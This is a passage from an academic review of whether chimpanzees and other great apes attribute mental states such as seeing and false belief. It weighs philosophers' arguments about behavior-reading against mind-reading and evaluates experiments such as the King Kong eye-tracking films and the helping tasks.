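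Halina bases her positive proposal on the work of the philosopher Deborah Mayo, who holds that data are good evidence for a claim only if the test would probably have shown the claim to be false if it were. Suppose a runner weighs fifty kilograms both before and after a marathon, on a scale that registers only changes of a kilogram or more. The readings are good evidence that she did not lose over five kilograms, because the scale would have shown such a loss. They are no evidence that she lost less than half a kilogram, although they fit that claim equally well. Halina argues that the experiments on chimpanzees tested mind-reading in Mayo's sense, because a lack of preference among the subordinates would have counted against it. They did not test behavior-reading in this sense, because skeptics have cited both successes and failures in its favor.

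Lurz's reply is hard to fault for any single experiment. If the subordinate does not know what her rival sees, she might be using the rival's line of gaze instead. She would then still choose the hidden food, and the test would not show that the mind-reading hypothesis is false. If she is using neither, she might well show no preference, which would count equally against both hypotheses. So the test is equally demanding for both. It does not matter that Hare's team did not intend to test the line-of-gaze rule, since what a result supports does not depend on the experimenter's intentions.

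Halina answers that this works only because Lurz has picked one rule. She asks whether anyone would have predicted the results from behavior-reading without already knowing them or using the mind-reading hypothesis as a guide. A chimpanzee might have learned any of countless regularities, and the general behavior-reading hypothesis does not specify which. Butterfill makes the same criticism of Penn and Povinelli's proposed rule that a subordinate should keep away from food if a dominant who is present has faced it. The rule fits the results well, but it only describes what the subordinates did.

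Lurz and Halina can both be right. Suppose, for illustration, that before the experiment a researcher assigns a probability of 50 percent each to mind-reading and behavior-reading. She splits the behavior-reading half equally among ten rules, so each rule gets 5 percent. Only the line-of-gaze rule, like mind-reading, would lead a subordinate to prefer the hidden food. If the subordinates do prefer it, the result eliminates the other nine rules. Mind-reading is still ten times as probable as the line-of-gaze rule, as Lurz's argument implies, but its odds against behavior-reading as a whole have risen from even to ten to one.

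Much depends on how the researcher divides that half. Chimpanzees were already known to follow gaze, so Lurz can reasonably say that the line-of-gaze rule deserved far more than a tenth of it. If the rule deserved nine tenths, the experiment would barely change the odds. The philosopher Mike Dacey pointed out in the same exchange that mind-reading also comes in many versions, because a chimpanzee might attribute only some mental states, and only in some situations. Supporters of mind-reading can also attribute failed predictions to other causes. When subordinates showed no reliable preference between two hidden pieces of food in 2001, Hare and colleagues blamed the setup. The premise about evidence is therefore correct, but it applies to one pair of hypotheses at a time, so it does not show that successful predictions fail to help answer the wider question.

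### Is this a special problem for animal minds?

Halina also argues, more ambitiously, that the logical problem is an ordinary feature of science. In 1958 the philosopher Carl Hempel described what he called the theoretician's dilemma. Scientists explain what they observe by things they cannot observe. A physicist, for example, explains the pattern of iron filings around a magnet by a magnetic field. If the explanation works, it connects observable facts, such as where the magnet is and how the filings lie. But then someone could write a law that connects those facts directly, without the field. Hempel did not conclude that scientists should give up fields, because he thought they should also ask whether a theory with unobservable things in it does more to advance their aims.

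Halina compares the mind-reading animal to Hempel's physicist because both explain what they observe by something they cannot observe. A skeptic can therefore always replace the animal's explanation with a rule that links observable cues directly to behavior. This would be impossible only if the animal detected mental states without using any cues, which would be telepathy. So no real mind-reader could pass a test that excluded every such rule.

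Halina concludes that skeptics must choose whether behavior-reading is a null hypothesis or a real hypothesis about chimpanzees. If it is a null hypothesis that researchers have to eliminate before they can claim any evidence of mind-reading, the demand is unreasonable because they can never eliminate it. If it is a real hypothesis, it needs its own evidence, and skeptics should say in advance which rules chimpanzees have. Meanwhile, researchers can rely on Mill's method of agreement, which draws evidence from a collection of experiments. Halina uses the skeptics' own definition of mind-reading here, since Penn and Povinelli had agreed that an animal reads minds if it groups together different-looking behaviors that result from the same mental state.

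Halina also called the skeptics' position a "second-order behaviorism", and most of Povinelli's direct reply is about that label. Behaviorists hoped to explain behavior without mentioning mental states. Povinelli credits chimpanzees with memories, goals and abstract categories, and denies only that they need to think about others' mental states to behave as they do in the experiments. He is right that this is not behaviorism in the usual sense, but Halina had already said so, and her main objection does not depend on the label.

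Povinelli also argues, more persuasively, that if a large collection of results counts as evidence because it fits mind-reading, then the many field observations of chimpanzees deceiving one another should count too. Researchers turned to experiments precisely because they thought such observations could be explained without mind-reading. He concludes that they must either accept that the experiments have the same weakness or admit that the experiments were never necessary. He overlooks that the experiments eliminated many minimal rules, such as the one about intimidating stares, which field observations can rarely do. But his argument does show that the number of favorable results is weak evidence by itself. Halina grants that journals tend not to publish negative results, which is another reason for caution.

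Butterfill accepts that the logical problem is a general skeptical problem, but not that the evidence therefore favors mind-reading. In *Three Responses to the Logical Problem*, he distinguishes tracking a mental state from representing it. An animal tracks what others see if its behavior reliably varies with what they see, and it could do this in many kinds of situation through a mixture of processes, some relying on simple cues. Experimenters have found that ring-tailed lemurs and marmosets also avoid food in a competitor's line of sight, and that dogs respond differently to a request depending on what the person can see. Few people would conclude from this that lemurs think about seeing. Halina can answer that the evidence on lemurs is much less varied. But Butterfill argues that variety shows how widely an animal tracks what others see, and that researchers still need an account of what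 representing it would involve.

### Would the argument show that humans do not read minds?

In *Chimpanzee Theory of Mind* (2005), the philosopher Kristin Andrews argues that if success on a prediction test is no evidence of mind-reading in chimpanzees, as Povinelli and Vonk reason, then it is no evidence of mind-reading in children either. A four-year-old could pass a false-belief task by using the rule that people look for things where they left them. She could have learned this rule from her own searches, without watching other people.

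Povinelli and Vonk partly agree. They wrote in 2003 that researchers who compare infants with older children face a similar problem, and in 2004 that people probably manage much of their social life by behavior-reading alone. Neither doubts that humans can read minds, so they must think there is some evidence for this besides correct predictions.

The argument also applies to humans, but it does not show that they don't read minds. Our confidence that they do comes from judging which explanation best fits a large body of evidence, not from any one test that excluded every explanation based on behavioral rules. Speech is part of that evidence. Children talk about what people think and want, and they explain mistakes by saying what someone didn't know. Speech is behavior too, so a determined skeptic could write rules connecting circumstances with sentences such as "he thinks it's in the box".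 Almost nobody takes such rules seriously, because a child's talk about minds is so varied and so closely connected with everything else she says and does. People also know from their own case what it is like to wonder what someone else is thinking.

Andrews wants researchers to judge chimpanzees as they judge children. "We must not ask more of the chimpanzee than we ask of the child," she writes. This is reasonable, but applying the same standard need not lead to the same verdict. There is much more evidence about children, and the richest evidence comes from conversation, which chimpanzees cannot provide. Andrews later compared the dispute to the philosophical problem of how anyone knows that other people have minds. In her comment on Halina, she doubted that any test yet devised could separate behavior-reading from mind-reading, because nobody knows how often an animal without a theory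 of mind would pass.

### Looking for explanations instead of predictions

Andrews also thinks that researchers have been studying the wrong activity. In Andrews's view, people attribute mental states such as beliefs and desires mostly to explain behavior, particularly when it surprises them because a familiar behavior rule has failed. Most researchers assume that people do this mainly to predict what others will do, but people have many other ways to predict behavior. Someone who hears that her hosts are very pious may expect a prayer before dinner without considering what they believe and without ever having eaten with a religious family. People also assume that others will do what they themselves would do, or go by what the situation usually calls for.

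She therefore proposed giving chimpanzees something to explain. A chimpanzee first gets used to wearing a bucket with a see-through visor and learns that it can still see. The experimenters then secretly swap the bucket for one that looks identical but blocks all vision. Another chimpanzee puts it on and starts behaving strangely. If the first chimpanzee goes over and examines the bucket, it may be trying to find out whether the other could see.

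A chimpanzee that inspects the bucket may also be checking whether something is wrong with it, as two of Andrews's students pointed out. Andrews accepts this and admits that no particular response would count as passing. A skeptic could also apply Lurz's recipe and propose that chimpanzees inspect any object that seems to have made another animal behave oddly. The experiment therefore does not solve the logical problem. Andrews meant it to add a different kind of evidence to the existing predictions. The result would be more informative if chimpanzees examined the visor in particular, or tried the bucket on and looked around.

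## What a representation of a mental state would add

Two chimpanzees could make the same choice in every food-competition experiment even if only one of them represents what her rival sees. That one must have something in her head that the other lacks. In *When does smart behaviour-reading become mind-reading?* (1996), the psychologist Andrew Whiten tried to work out what that might be. He treated mind-reading as a special kind of behavior-reading, since even a mind-reader has to start from observable cues.

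### One state in place of many links

His answer borrows the idea of an intervening variable, which psychologists use to explain the behavior of laboratory animals. An intervening variable is a single internal state that many cues affect and that in turn affects many responses. Heyes (2014), in *Animal mindreading*, illustrates it with thirst. A rat may have gone hours without water, eaten dry food or had an injection of salt water. Each of these affects how fast it presses a lever for fluid, how much it drinks and how much bitter quinine it will tolerate. A psychologist could describe the effect of each treatment on each behavior separately, but it is simpler to suppose that all three treatments make the rat thirsty and that thirst changes all three behaviors.

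On Whiten's account, a mind-reading animal explains other animals' behavior in the same way. Suppose a chimpanzee has seen another, B, hide food somewhere, watch someone else hide it there, or watch someone glance at the place. She may treat all three as cases of "B knows there is food there". If B is a dominant rival, she can conclude that there is no point in trying to get there first or in acting as if the place were empty. If B is a partner, she can conclude that she needn't signal where the food is.

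Now add a fourth cue, such as B sniffing at the place. An animal that links each of the four cues separately to each of the three responses needs 4 × 3 = 12 links. An animal that links the four cues to one intermediate state, and that state to the three responses, needs only 4 + 3 = 7. The saving depends on how many cues and responses there are:

| Cues | Responses | Separate links | Links through one state |
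|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 12 | 7 |
| 10 | 6 | 60 | 16 |

With only one response, an intermediate state adds an extra link. Separate links therefore look simplest when an experiment records a single choice.

The intermediate state also makes learning faster. If an animal with this state discovers a fifth sign that B knows where the food is, it needs only one new link, from the sign to the state, to produce all three responses, instead of a separate link to each. Whiten proposed testing for this by checking whether a new cue produces the same responses as the familiar ones.

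Heyes doubts that this test would work. She imagines a chimpanzee, Arthur, who has learned to hold back from food after seeing a dominant rival hide it or watch someone hide it. Arthur then sees the rival watching someone glance at the food's location, and he holds back again, although he has never lost food after seeing such glances. He may be attributing knowledge to his rival, or he may be holding back because the glancing looks like the hiding scenes. Animals that hide food also tend to glance at the spot, so Arthur may have come to associate glancing with hiding, and a glance may now remind him of it. Experiments have shown that rats form such indirect associations. An experimenter would have to control both how similar the cues look to Arthur and whether he has seen them together before, which is difficult with an adult chimpanzee whose past nobody has recorded.

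### A category of behavior could do the same job

A larger problem is that even a clean result on Whiten's test would show only that some state inside the animal connects the cues to the responses, not that this state is about a mind. It could be an abstract category of behavior, such as "B was facing the food when it reached its present place". Four cues could feed into that category and three responses could depend on it, again with seven links. Povinelli and Vonk have always credited chimpanzees with abstract categories of behavior, so their account reduces the number of links as much as Whiten's does.

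The saving does count against skeptics who think that chimpanzees have only a long list of separate habits. It is also a problem for Penn and Povinelli, who concede that grouping behaviors by a shared mental state counts as mind-reading. Andrews points out in *Snipping or Editing?* (2016) that the skeptic's challenge is much easier to meet if any unifying state is enough. If the state must represent a mental state as mental, the challenge may be impossible to meet with any behavioral test.

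### Sober's two chains

The philosopher Elliott Sober approached the question by asking what causes what. In Andrews's account of his book *Ockham's Razors* (2015), he represents the two explanations of the food-competition results as causal chains:

- **Mind-reading:** the dominant's behavior → the subordinate's beliefs about that behavior → the subordinate's beliefs about the dominant's mind → the subordinate's behavior
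- **Behavior-reading:** the dominant's behavior → the subordinate's beliefs about that behavior → the subordinate's behavior

The behavior-reading chain is one step shorter, which is why Povinelli and Vonk consider it simpler. In *Ockham's Razor and Chimpanzee Mind-Reading*, Sober (2018) explains why researchers can't determine which chain is right by counting how often a given situation leads to a given response. Adding or removing a step in the middle of a chain need not change how often its beginning leads to its end.

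Comparing two responses can help show whether they share an internal cause. A situation might produce both responses through a single internal state, or it might produce each by a separate route. Suppose, for illustration, that a chimpanzee makes a stealthy choice on 80 percent of trials in each of two tasks. If the choices come about independently, she should make both on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 percent of the occasions when she faces the two tasks together. If one internal state produces both choices, and she makes neither without it, she should make both on 80 percent of those occasions.

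Sober suggested building such a test from two experiments by Alicia Melis, Call and Tomasello (2006), in which chimpanzees stole food from a human competitor. In one, they mostly reached through an opaque tunnel instead of a transparent one. In the other, they chose between silent and noisy trapdoors. Sober would give a chimpanzee both tasks in quick succession. A mind-reader who is thinking about what the competitor can see should also be more likely to think about what the competitor can hear, so her two choices should be correlated. A behavior-reader has learned about tunnels and noise separately, so once the situation is taken into account, her choice in one task should not help predict her choice in the other.

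A correlation could have a simpler explanation, since a chimpanzee may be more careful about everything on days when it is hungrier or more alert. An experimenter would have to rule this out. There is also some reason to expect no correlation. The Leipzig chimpanzees who avoided food their rivals could see did not avoid food their rivals could have heard, which suggests that sight and sound may not feed into one state in chimpanzees.

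Andrews raised a deeper objection by asking why a mind-reader would connect seeing with hearing. Presumably the mind-reader has learned that being seen and being heard both lead to someone taking the food. But a behavior-reader has had the same experiences and can also form a category from them, and Andrews suggested *detection*. Litmus paper detects acid without having a mind, so an animal could think of its competitor as a detector without thinking of it as aware of anything. A chimpanzee could group hiding behind a rock with suppressing a food call because both had kept it from being detected in the past. It would then choose the opaque tunnel and the quiet trapdoor together, just as Sober's mind-reader would. Sober had acknowledged that his test would fail if the behavior-reader had such a unifying category.

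The skeptic also needs an intermediate state to explain why an animal treats so many different situations alike. The skeptic labels that state "has a line of gaze to" or "detects" instead of "sees" or "notices", so the explanation has just as many steps. Andrews therefore describes the two hypotheses as disagreeing only about the content of the animal's knowledge. She concludes that the contrast between them rests on an artificial separation between knowing about behavior and knowing about minds. In some cases, she argues, knowing how behaviors are connected is the same thing as knowing about a mental state.

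That conclusion is attractive if a mental state is just whatever connects certain causes with certain effects, because an animal that has grasped all the connections has then grasped the state. Someone who thinks there is more to seeing than its causes and effects will reply that the animal still doesn't understand that its rival is aware of anything. This reply is coherent, but that understanding would be very hard to test for, since it might not change anything the animal does.

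### Whether the intermediate state earns its place

Sober had also tried to support mind-reading with model selection, a set of statistical methods for deciding how complicated a model should be. The philosopher Hayley Clatterbuck (2015), in *Chimpanzee Mindreading and the Value of Parsimonious Mental Models*, argues that this attempt did not answer the logical problem. She proposes instead applying these methods to the models that chimpanzees themselves use to predict one another, and asking whether a chimpanzee would predict better with an intermediate state than without one.

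A model with many adjustable parts can fit past observations very closely, but some of what it fits will be coincidence, which will make its later predictions worse. Akaike's criterion, a standard correction for this, takes the logarithm of the probability that the fitted model gives to the observations and subtracts one for each adjustable part. Suppose each link in Whiten's example has one adjustable strength. The model with twelve links then has five more adjustable parts than the model with seven. To score as well, it has to make the chimpanzee's past observations about 150 times as probable as the smaller model does (*e*⁵ is roughly 148). If the four cues have similar effects because they all give B the same knowledge, the extra links will rarely improve the fit that much, and the chimpanzee with the intermediate state will predict better from limited experience. If the cues have quite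 different effects, lumping them together will make her predictions worse.

This explains why natural selection might favor intermediate states, which Whiten's count of links did not do by itself. But as Clatterbuck points out in *Using causal models to think about mindreading*, researchers can know why an intermediate state would be useful without knowing how to find out whether an animal has one. She also notes that Whiten called mind-reading models "more economical of representational resources", which should benefit small brains most, yet the best candidates for mind-reading are primates and crows with large brains. A plausible explanation is that such a model takes few resources to use but many to discover, because the animal has to notice a pattern across many situations that look nothing alike.

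The calculation gives the same result whether the intermediate state represents knowledge or a category of behavior. Clatterbuck's argument is therefore a good reason to expect some unifying state in animals with complicated social lives, but the skeptic can accept it and still ask what that state represents.

### What makes a state about seeing

Suppose a chimpanzee has an internal state that becomes active when a dominant chimpanzee's eyes point at food with nothing in between. Before researchers can test whether this state represents the dominant as seeing the food or only represents a line of gaze, they have to say what would make it represent one rather than the other. The philosopher Cameron Buckner calls this the semantic problem in *The Semantic Problem(s) with Research on Animal Mind-Reading*, and he thinks researchers should have faced it before they argued about evidence.

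The same problem arises when people think about ordinary things such as cows. People recognize cows by their looks, their mooing and the smell of manure. Someone could dress a horse as a cow, play moos from a hidden loudspeaker and add the smell, and most people would take it for a cow. Our idea of a cow therefore matches these signs more reliably than it matches actual cows. Yet hardly anyone concludes that people can think only about looks, moos and smells, and not about cows. A skeptic who says that chimpanzees represent only the signs of seeing needs to explain why the same reasoning doesn't apply to people and cows.

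Many philosophers would explain what a state represents by its function. On this view, the chimpanzee's state represents seeing because lines of gaze matter to chimpanzees only as a sign of what others see. If chimpanzees had always been blind and found things by touch, tracking lines of gaze would have been useless to them. Some versions of this view are generous enough to credit an animal with representing seeing even if it had one fixed reaction to eyes and could never learn another, provided that the reaction was useful because eyes see. Claims about what would have evolved in a world of blind chimpanzees are also hard to test.

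Buckner prefers a 1986 proposal by the philosopher Fred Dretske, which looks at how an animal's responses change as it learns. On this account, a state represents seeing if the animal can notice when its usual signs have misled it and revise them, and if the revisions tend to bring the state closer to what others actually see. The animal should be able to learn some new signs and combine them with old ones in new situations. It need not be able to learn every sign, and it can go on making mistakes. Buckner points out that people also make mistakes. The psychologists David Landy and Robert Goldstone found that irrelevant changes in spacing affected students' judgments about whether equations were valid. Buckner also thinks there need be no sharp point at which an animal starts to represent seeing.

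A blind rival can reveal whether a chimpanzee represents what others see or only their lines of gaze. Suppose a dominant's eyes are open and pointed at a banana, but he cannot see it. A subordinate who meets him for the first time should avoid the banana in either case, because she has no evidence that he is blind. After she has taken a few bananas in front of him without his noticing, she will learn to ignore his eyes if she is tracking what he sees, but will keep avoiding food his eyes point at if she is tracking only his line of gaze. Buckner suggests experiments with such "blind" agents, and with settings where the usual relation is reversed, so that only the food in a rival's line of gaze is safe to take.

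Learning to ignore a blind rival's eyes would be weak evidence that the subordinate represents seeing, since she may just have learned that this rival never goes for food he faces. She could learn the same thing about a rival who had eaten his fill. But if someone drops food noisily, the blind rival should come for it and the full one should not. A subordinate who expected this the first time, from having watched one rival bump into things and the other eat, would be using something much closer to a concept of seeing than a rule about where eyes point. A skeptic could explain this with another rule, about animals that bump into things, but a system that kept acquiring such rules and correcting them to better track what others see is just what Buckner means by a representation of seeing.

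Buckner also proposes a test of whether chimpanzees can combine signs. A subordinate would first look into an enclosure from a place where she could see the barriers but not the food, and then from another where she could see the food but not the barriers. She would not be able to see the dominant's eyes from either place. To choose the safe piece of food, she would have to combine the two views and work out which piece he could not see.

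A skeptic can accept Buckner's whole account and still say that chimpanzees learn only about lines of gaze. Buckner replies that chimpanzees have no need to track lines of gaze for their own sake. The subordinate wants to avoid a beating, and a dominant attacks because he sees her take the food, not because of where his eyes point. Buckner contrasts this case with weight, which Povinelli doubts that chimpanzees understand. Chimpanzees choose stones for cracking nuts partly by how heavy they are, but they may represent only the effort of lifting them. Effort is unpleasant in itself, so chimpanzees have a reason to track it whether or not they understand weight.

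The contrast is a good one, but an animal may need to track something without managing to do so. Buckner admits that the evidence is inconclusive. Chimpanzees combine several signs, including body direction, whether the gaze ends on a plausible object, and the kind of barrier in the way. Lurz thinks all of these could help them perceive a single relation, the line of gaze. In *Basic social cognition without mindreading*, the philosopher Daniel Hutto (2015) follows Buckner in looking to theory to defeat the behavior-reading explanations, but denies that basic social abilities require mind-reading.

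## False belief and where apes look

A false-belief task requires more of a chimpanzee than a test of whether it understands what others see or know. If a chimpanzee sees a banana moved while its rival isn't looking, it must set aside what it knows about the banana's location to predict where the rival will search. It must also treat the rival as mistaken rather than just ignorant, because an ignorant rival might search anywhere. In 2008, Call and Tomasello found no evidence that chimpanzees could pass such a task, based on experiments in which apes had to choose a container.

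### Choosing the wrong container

In *Chimpanzees know what others know, but not what they believe* (2008), Kaminski, Call and Tomasello tested knowledge and false belief with nearly the same game. In the false-belief version, two chimpanzees, a subject and a competitor, sat on opposite sides of a table with three cups and watched the experimenter put a piece of banana under one cup. The experimenter then lifted the banana and either put it back or moved it to another cup. On half the trials, a screen kept the competitor from seeing this. The competitor chose first, out of the subject's sight. The subject could then try one of the three cups or settle for a piece of apple that was always available at its side.

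A competitor who did not see the banana moved will pick the old cup, so the banana should still be on the table, whereas one who missed only the banana being lifted and put back still knows where it is and has probably taken it. Six-year-old children used this difference, but the eight chimpanzees did not. The chimpanzees went for the banana more often when the competitor had not seen the last handling, but it made no difference whether the experimenter had moved the banana or put it back. They acted as though a competitor who misses the latest event does not know where the banana is, even when it is still where she last saw it.

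Other tests used human partners. In 1999 Call and Tomasello had a helper mark the box that contained food. When the helper had not seen the boxes being switched and marked the wrong one, five-year-old children chose the other box, but apes and four-year-olds did not. In a similar task by Sanjida O'Connell and Robin Dunbar, four chimpanzees chose correctly when the helper was mistaken but failed when she was right, so they had probably not understood the task. In 2009 Carla Krachun and colleagues replaced the helper with a competitor, in case chimpanzees found helpfulness confusing. When the competitor reached for the wrong container, the apes chose it too. In one version they more often glanced at the right container first when the competitor was mistaken, but not in a second version.

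Krachun, Carpenter and colleagues (2010), in *A New Change-of-Contents False Belief Test*, tried a task that involved neither helping nor competing. Five chimpanzees learned that an experimenter always hid grapes in a blue container and bananas in a white one. She then put a grape in a small yellow box and left the room. While she was away, a second experimenter swapped the grape for a slice of banana. When the first experimenter came back, she hid the closed box behind a screen. She still thought it held a grape, so a chimpanzee that understood her mistake should have looked in the blue container.

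The chimpanzees chose correctly on nearly 80 percent of trials when the experimenter had watched the swap, and on about 30 percent when she had not. They did no better after some had been tricked by a swap themselves, or when she stayed in the room with her back turned. They also looked back and forth between the containers about equally often whether or not she was mistaken. But the sample was only five chimpanzees, and they had needed an average of 25 training sessions to learn where each food went. They may simply have kept following what they had learned, that banana in the box means the white container. Krachun and colleagues doubted this because the chimpanzees usually looked at both containers before choosing, but an animal can hesitate and still fall back on a habit.

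### The King Kong films

In 1994 Wendy Clements and Josef Perner found that three-year-olds who gave the wrong answer in a false-belief task often looked toward the right place. Researchers can measure anticipatory looking, or gaze directed to a place before an event happens there, without training the subjects or asking them for an answer. In 2007 Victoria Southgate, Atsushi Senju and Gergely Csibra used it to test two-year-olds with a wordless false-belief film, and most of the toddlers seemed to pass.

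Kano, Krupenye and colleagues (2017) recall in *Eye tracking uncovered great apes' ability to anticipate that other individuals will...* that apes found that film boring and most would not watch it to the end, even when the researchers sped it up. Apes did watch fights, so the team wrote new films about a feud between a man and a person in an ape costume called King Kong. The apes sipped juice from a dispenser while an infrared camera tracked their eyes. One bonobo had stopped drinking to watch an earlier film of this kind.

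Krupenye, Kano and colleagues, in *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs* (2016), used two stories. In the first, a man chases King Kong, who hides in one of two haystacks. In the second, King Kong steals a stone from the man and hides it in one of two boxes. Each ape first saw two introductory scenes, one for each hiding place, in which the man watched the hiding and then searched in the right place. These scenes showed that either place could be used and that the man was looking for King Kong or the stone.

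Each ape then saw one test scene, in one of two versions. In both, the man watches King Kong put the stone in the first box. In one version, he leaves after watching King Kong move it to the second box. In the other, he leaves before the move. In both, King Kong then takes the stone away, and the man comes back and reaches toward a point midway between the two empty boxes. The reach lasts four and a half seconds, and the film ends before he touches either box. The measure is which box the ape looks at first.

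The two versions require opposite answers, which rules out several simple ways of succeeding:

| What might guide the ape's look | Man saw the move | Man missed the move |
|---|---|---|
| The man's false belief | Second box | First box |
| The first place the stone was | First box | First box |
| The last place the stone was | Second box | Second box |
| The last box King Kong handled | Second box | Second box |
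| The last box that drew the man's attention | First box | First box |
| The box where the man last saw the stone | Second box | First box |

For the fifth row, the researchers added an action to the version in which the man sees the move. While the man is still there, King Kong touches the empty first box in front of him. An ape that follows any one of the cues in the middle four rows will look at the wrong box in one of the versions. Merely expecting the man to make a mistake out of ignorance cannot explain a correct look either, because both boxes are empty and the ape would have no reason to favor one.

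In the haystack experiment, 30 of the 40 chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans looked at one of the hiding places during the man's approach. Of these, 20 looked first at the target, the place where he wrongly believed King Kong was hiding. Apes looking at random would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in ten (P = 0.098), so this result alone is weak. In the box experiment, 22 of 30 apes looked at one of the boxes, and 17 of those 22 looked first at the target (P = 0.016). For the 29 apes that took part in both experiments, the combined preference for the target would arise by chance much less often (P = 0.001), and it was statistically significant in each version of the test scene. Krupenye and colleagues found no significant difference between the species.

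The apes had never seen the man search while mistaken, so they could not have learned the answer from the films. But the first and last rows of the table are identical. Krupenye and colleagues acknowledged that success on any false-belief task in which an object is moved could, in principle, be explained by the rule that agents search for things where they last saw them. This rule is the complementary behavior-reading hypothesis for the task. The two versions of the test scene cannot distinguish it from mind-reading, because a false belief about where something is normally comes from having last seen it there.

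They preferred the mind-reading explanation for reasons outside the experiment. They argued that such a rule could not easily explain all the other evidence on apes, and they pointed to tests in which a subject has to use its own experience of seeing through an object. They had also tried to make the events unfamiliar, since apes have no experience of men attacking haystacks. This helps less than it might seem to, because the rule involves only an agent, an object and a place, and an ape has seen plenty of each.

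Kano and colleagues suggested that the rule would not apply to a test in which the contents of a box change, because the object sought does not move. But a skeptic could easily adapt the rule so that people treat a box according to what they last saw go into it. Chimpanzees had also already failed a test of this kind in 2010.

### The green shirt

In *Apes Submentalise* (2017), Heyes offered an explanation that requires even less of the apes than a behavior rule does. She proposed that they might be submentalizing, her term for general processes of attention and memory that produce results resembling mind-reading. She agreed that the experiment had set a new standard, partly because the eye-tracker showed that the apes had watched the stone move while the man was away. But eye-tracking shows what an animal takes in, and gives little indication of what it will remember.

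In the box film, the man wears a bright green shirt. Suppose an ape ignores the story and remembers a few striking facts, including which box held the stone while there was green on the screen. When the green disappears and then returns, it reminds the ape where the stone was when green was last present, and the ape looks there. That is the second box if the man saw the move and the first if he missed it. The ape therefore looks at the correct box in both versions without expecting anyone to do anything. Heyes also suggested that the position of the green shape relative to the boxes might direct the ape's visual search, as repeated spatial patterns can in experiments on adult humans.

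Unlike the rule about where agents last saw things, this explanation relies on cues that a mind-reader could ignore. Colors and shapes should work as reminders whether or not they belong to a person, so Heyes proposed showing apes the same film with the actors replaced by shapes.

The researchers accepted her challenge and discussed the design with her. In *A test of the submentalizing hypothesis*, Krupenye, Kano and colleagues (2017) replaced the man with a green semicircle and King Kong with a gray triangle, and kept the stone, the boxes and the order of events. If reminders were enough to guide the apes' looking, the apes should have looked mainly at the box that had held the stone when the semicircle was last present. Of 43 apes, 22 looked at either box, and 14 of these looked first at the predicted box, which was not a significant difference (P = 0.28). They also did not look at the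 predicted box significantly longer than at the other.

Krupenye and colleagues concluded that they had found no evidence that submentalizing was responsible for the original result. That is accurate, but their experiment was unlikely to settle the question. The apes favored the target by 14 to 8 with the shapes and by 17 to 5 with the man. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for comparing small counts, gives P of about 0.51 for the difference between those splits, so there is no good evidence that the apes' preference was weaker with the shapes. Even if Heyes were completely right, and the apes' true rate of looking at the target were 77 percent in both films, there would still have been nearly a 40 percent chance of a result that was not statistically significant, because only 22 apes looked at a box.

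Fewer apes looked at the boxes in the control film than in the film with the man (51 percent compared with 73 percent). This is some evidence that the man mattered, but the difference falls short of the usual threshold for significance, and the apes may just have found moving shapes less exciting than a fight. They watched the key events closely in both films, which is evidence against simple boredom, but they could have watched the shapes move without caring what would happen next.

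*Submentalizing Cannot Explain Belief-Based Action Anticipation in Apes* (2017), a reply to Heyes by Kano, Krupenye and colleagues, also relied on other evidence. In 2014 Kano and Call had shown apes a hand that repeatedly grasped one of two objects. After the objects changed places, the apes looked toward the hand's usual object when the hand moved toward the middle. When a mechanical claw did the same, they looked at both objects equally. This supports the view that apes treat agents differently from things, but it concerns goals rather than beliefs. Kano and colleagues also argued that submentalizing requires a different mechanism for each experiment. That is a fair objection to explaining all the ape results this way, but it matters less for a claim about one film. The title of their reply is therefore stronger than the evidence supports, although no evidence from apes supports the green-shirt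 explanation either.

### Helping a man who is mistaken

Kano and colleagues considered three reasons why apes might understand false beliefs yet have repeatedly chosen the wrong container. The apes may have only an implicit understanding that guides their eyes but not their decisions, perhaps because a separate system tracks belief-like states. Watching the films may also be easier than choosing a container, since the ape need not act and the object is gone, so the ape is not drawn to look at its real location. And a chimpanzee competing for food may be too excited to think carefully, whereas a film of someone else's fight holds its attention without giving it anything to compete for.

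Buttelmann, Buttelmann and colleagues (2017), in *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task*, report choices that fit a false-belief interpretation better than the earlier ones did. They first taught 34 chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans to unlock boxes by sliding a bolt. In the test, a man put an object in one of two boxes, and an assistant moved it to the other and locked both. The man either watched this or was out of the room. He then tugged at the now-empty box where he had put the object, couldn't open it, and pushed both boxes toward the ape.

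How the ape should help depends on what the man believes. If he did not see the object being moved, he probably wants the object, so the ape should unlock the other box. If he saw the move, he knows the box he is tugging at is empty and must want it open for some other reason, so the ape should unlock that box. The apes got a grape whichever box they opened, so the reward did not teach them which one to choose.

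When the man was mistaken, the apes unlocked the box with the object on 76.5 percent of trials, compared with 53.1 percent when he was not (P = 0.015). A second experiment with 29 of the same apes tested whether they were responding only to his ignorance. In one condition, he watched the assistant put the object in a box before she secretly moved it. In the other, he left while she was still holding it, so he had no particular belief about where it was. The apes chose the box with the object on 72 percent of trials in the first condition and 50.1 percent in the second (P = 0.027).

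These results are harder to attribute to reminders or stray glances, since the apes had to work a bolt. But when the man was not mistaken, the apes chose between the boxes at random. If they had understood what he knew, they should have favored the empty box he was tugging at. Buttelmann and colleagues suggest that apes find it hard to understand why anyone would want to open an empty box, and note that sixteen-month-olds in an earlier study showed the same pattern.

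A behavior rule fits the results at least as well. Suppose an ape expects that someone who struggles with the place where he last saw an object wants that object. Under this rule, the ape would fetch the object for the mistaken man. The rule doesn't favor any choice when the man watched the object being moved, or when he last saw it in the assistant's hands, and in both conditions the apes chose at random. The rule was formulated after the results were known, so it didn't predict them, but it shows that the logical problem applies to helping as well as looking.

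Alternatively, the apes may have attributed a goal to the man without attributing a belief. In the second experiment, the mistaken man leaned over the box that held the object and told the ape twice that the object was in there. The ignorant man leaned over the open, empty box and said twice that it was made of wood. The apes presumably did not understand the words, but they could have noticed that the man was attending to the object in one condition and to the box in the other. An ape that helps people get whatever they have shown interest in would then have more reason to fetch the object for the mistaken man. This would require some mind-reading, but not an understanding of false belief.

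### How far to trust anticipatory looks

The design of the King Kong films was based on a 2007 infant experiment, and the films were persuasive partly because people believed that design worked. The experiment's conclusion was based on 20 toddlers. Several teams later failed to reproduce the finding in toddlers, older children or adults, though most had changed the procedure in some way.

Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, stayed much closer to the original study. Their team included Southgate and Csibra, used the original films with one sound changed, and published its plan before testing 160 two-year-olds in Copenhagen and Budapest. Following the original method, they counted only toddlers who paid attention and had looked in the correct place during the second introductory scene, where the woman in the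 film knows where the ball is. That left 49 toddlers, 22 of whom looked first at the correct side in the false-belief scene, about what guessing would produce.

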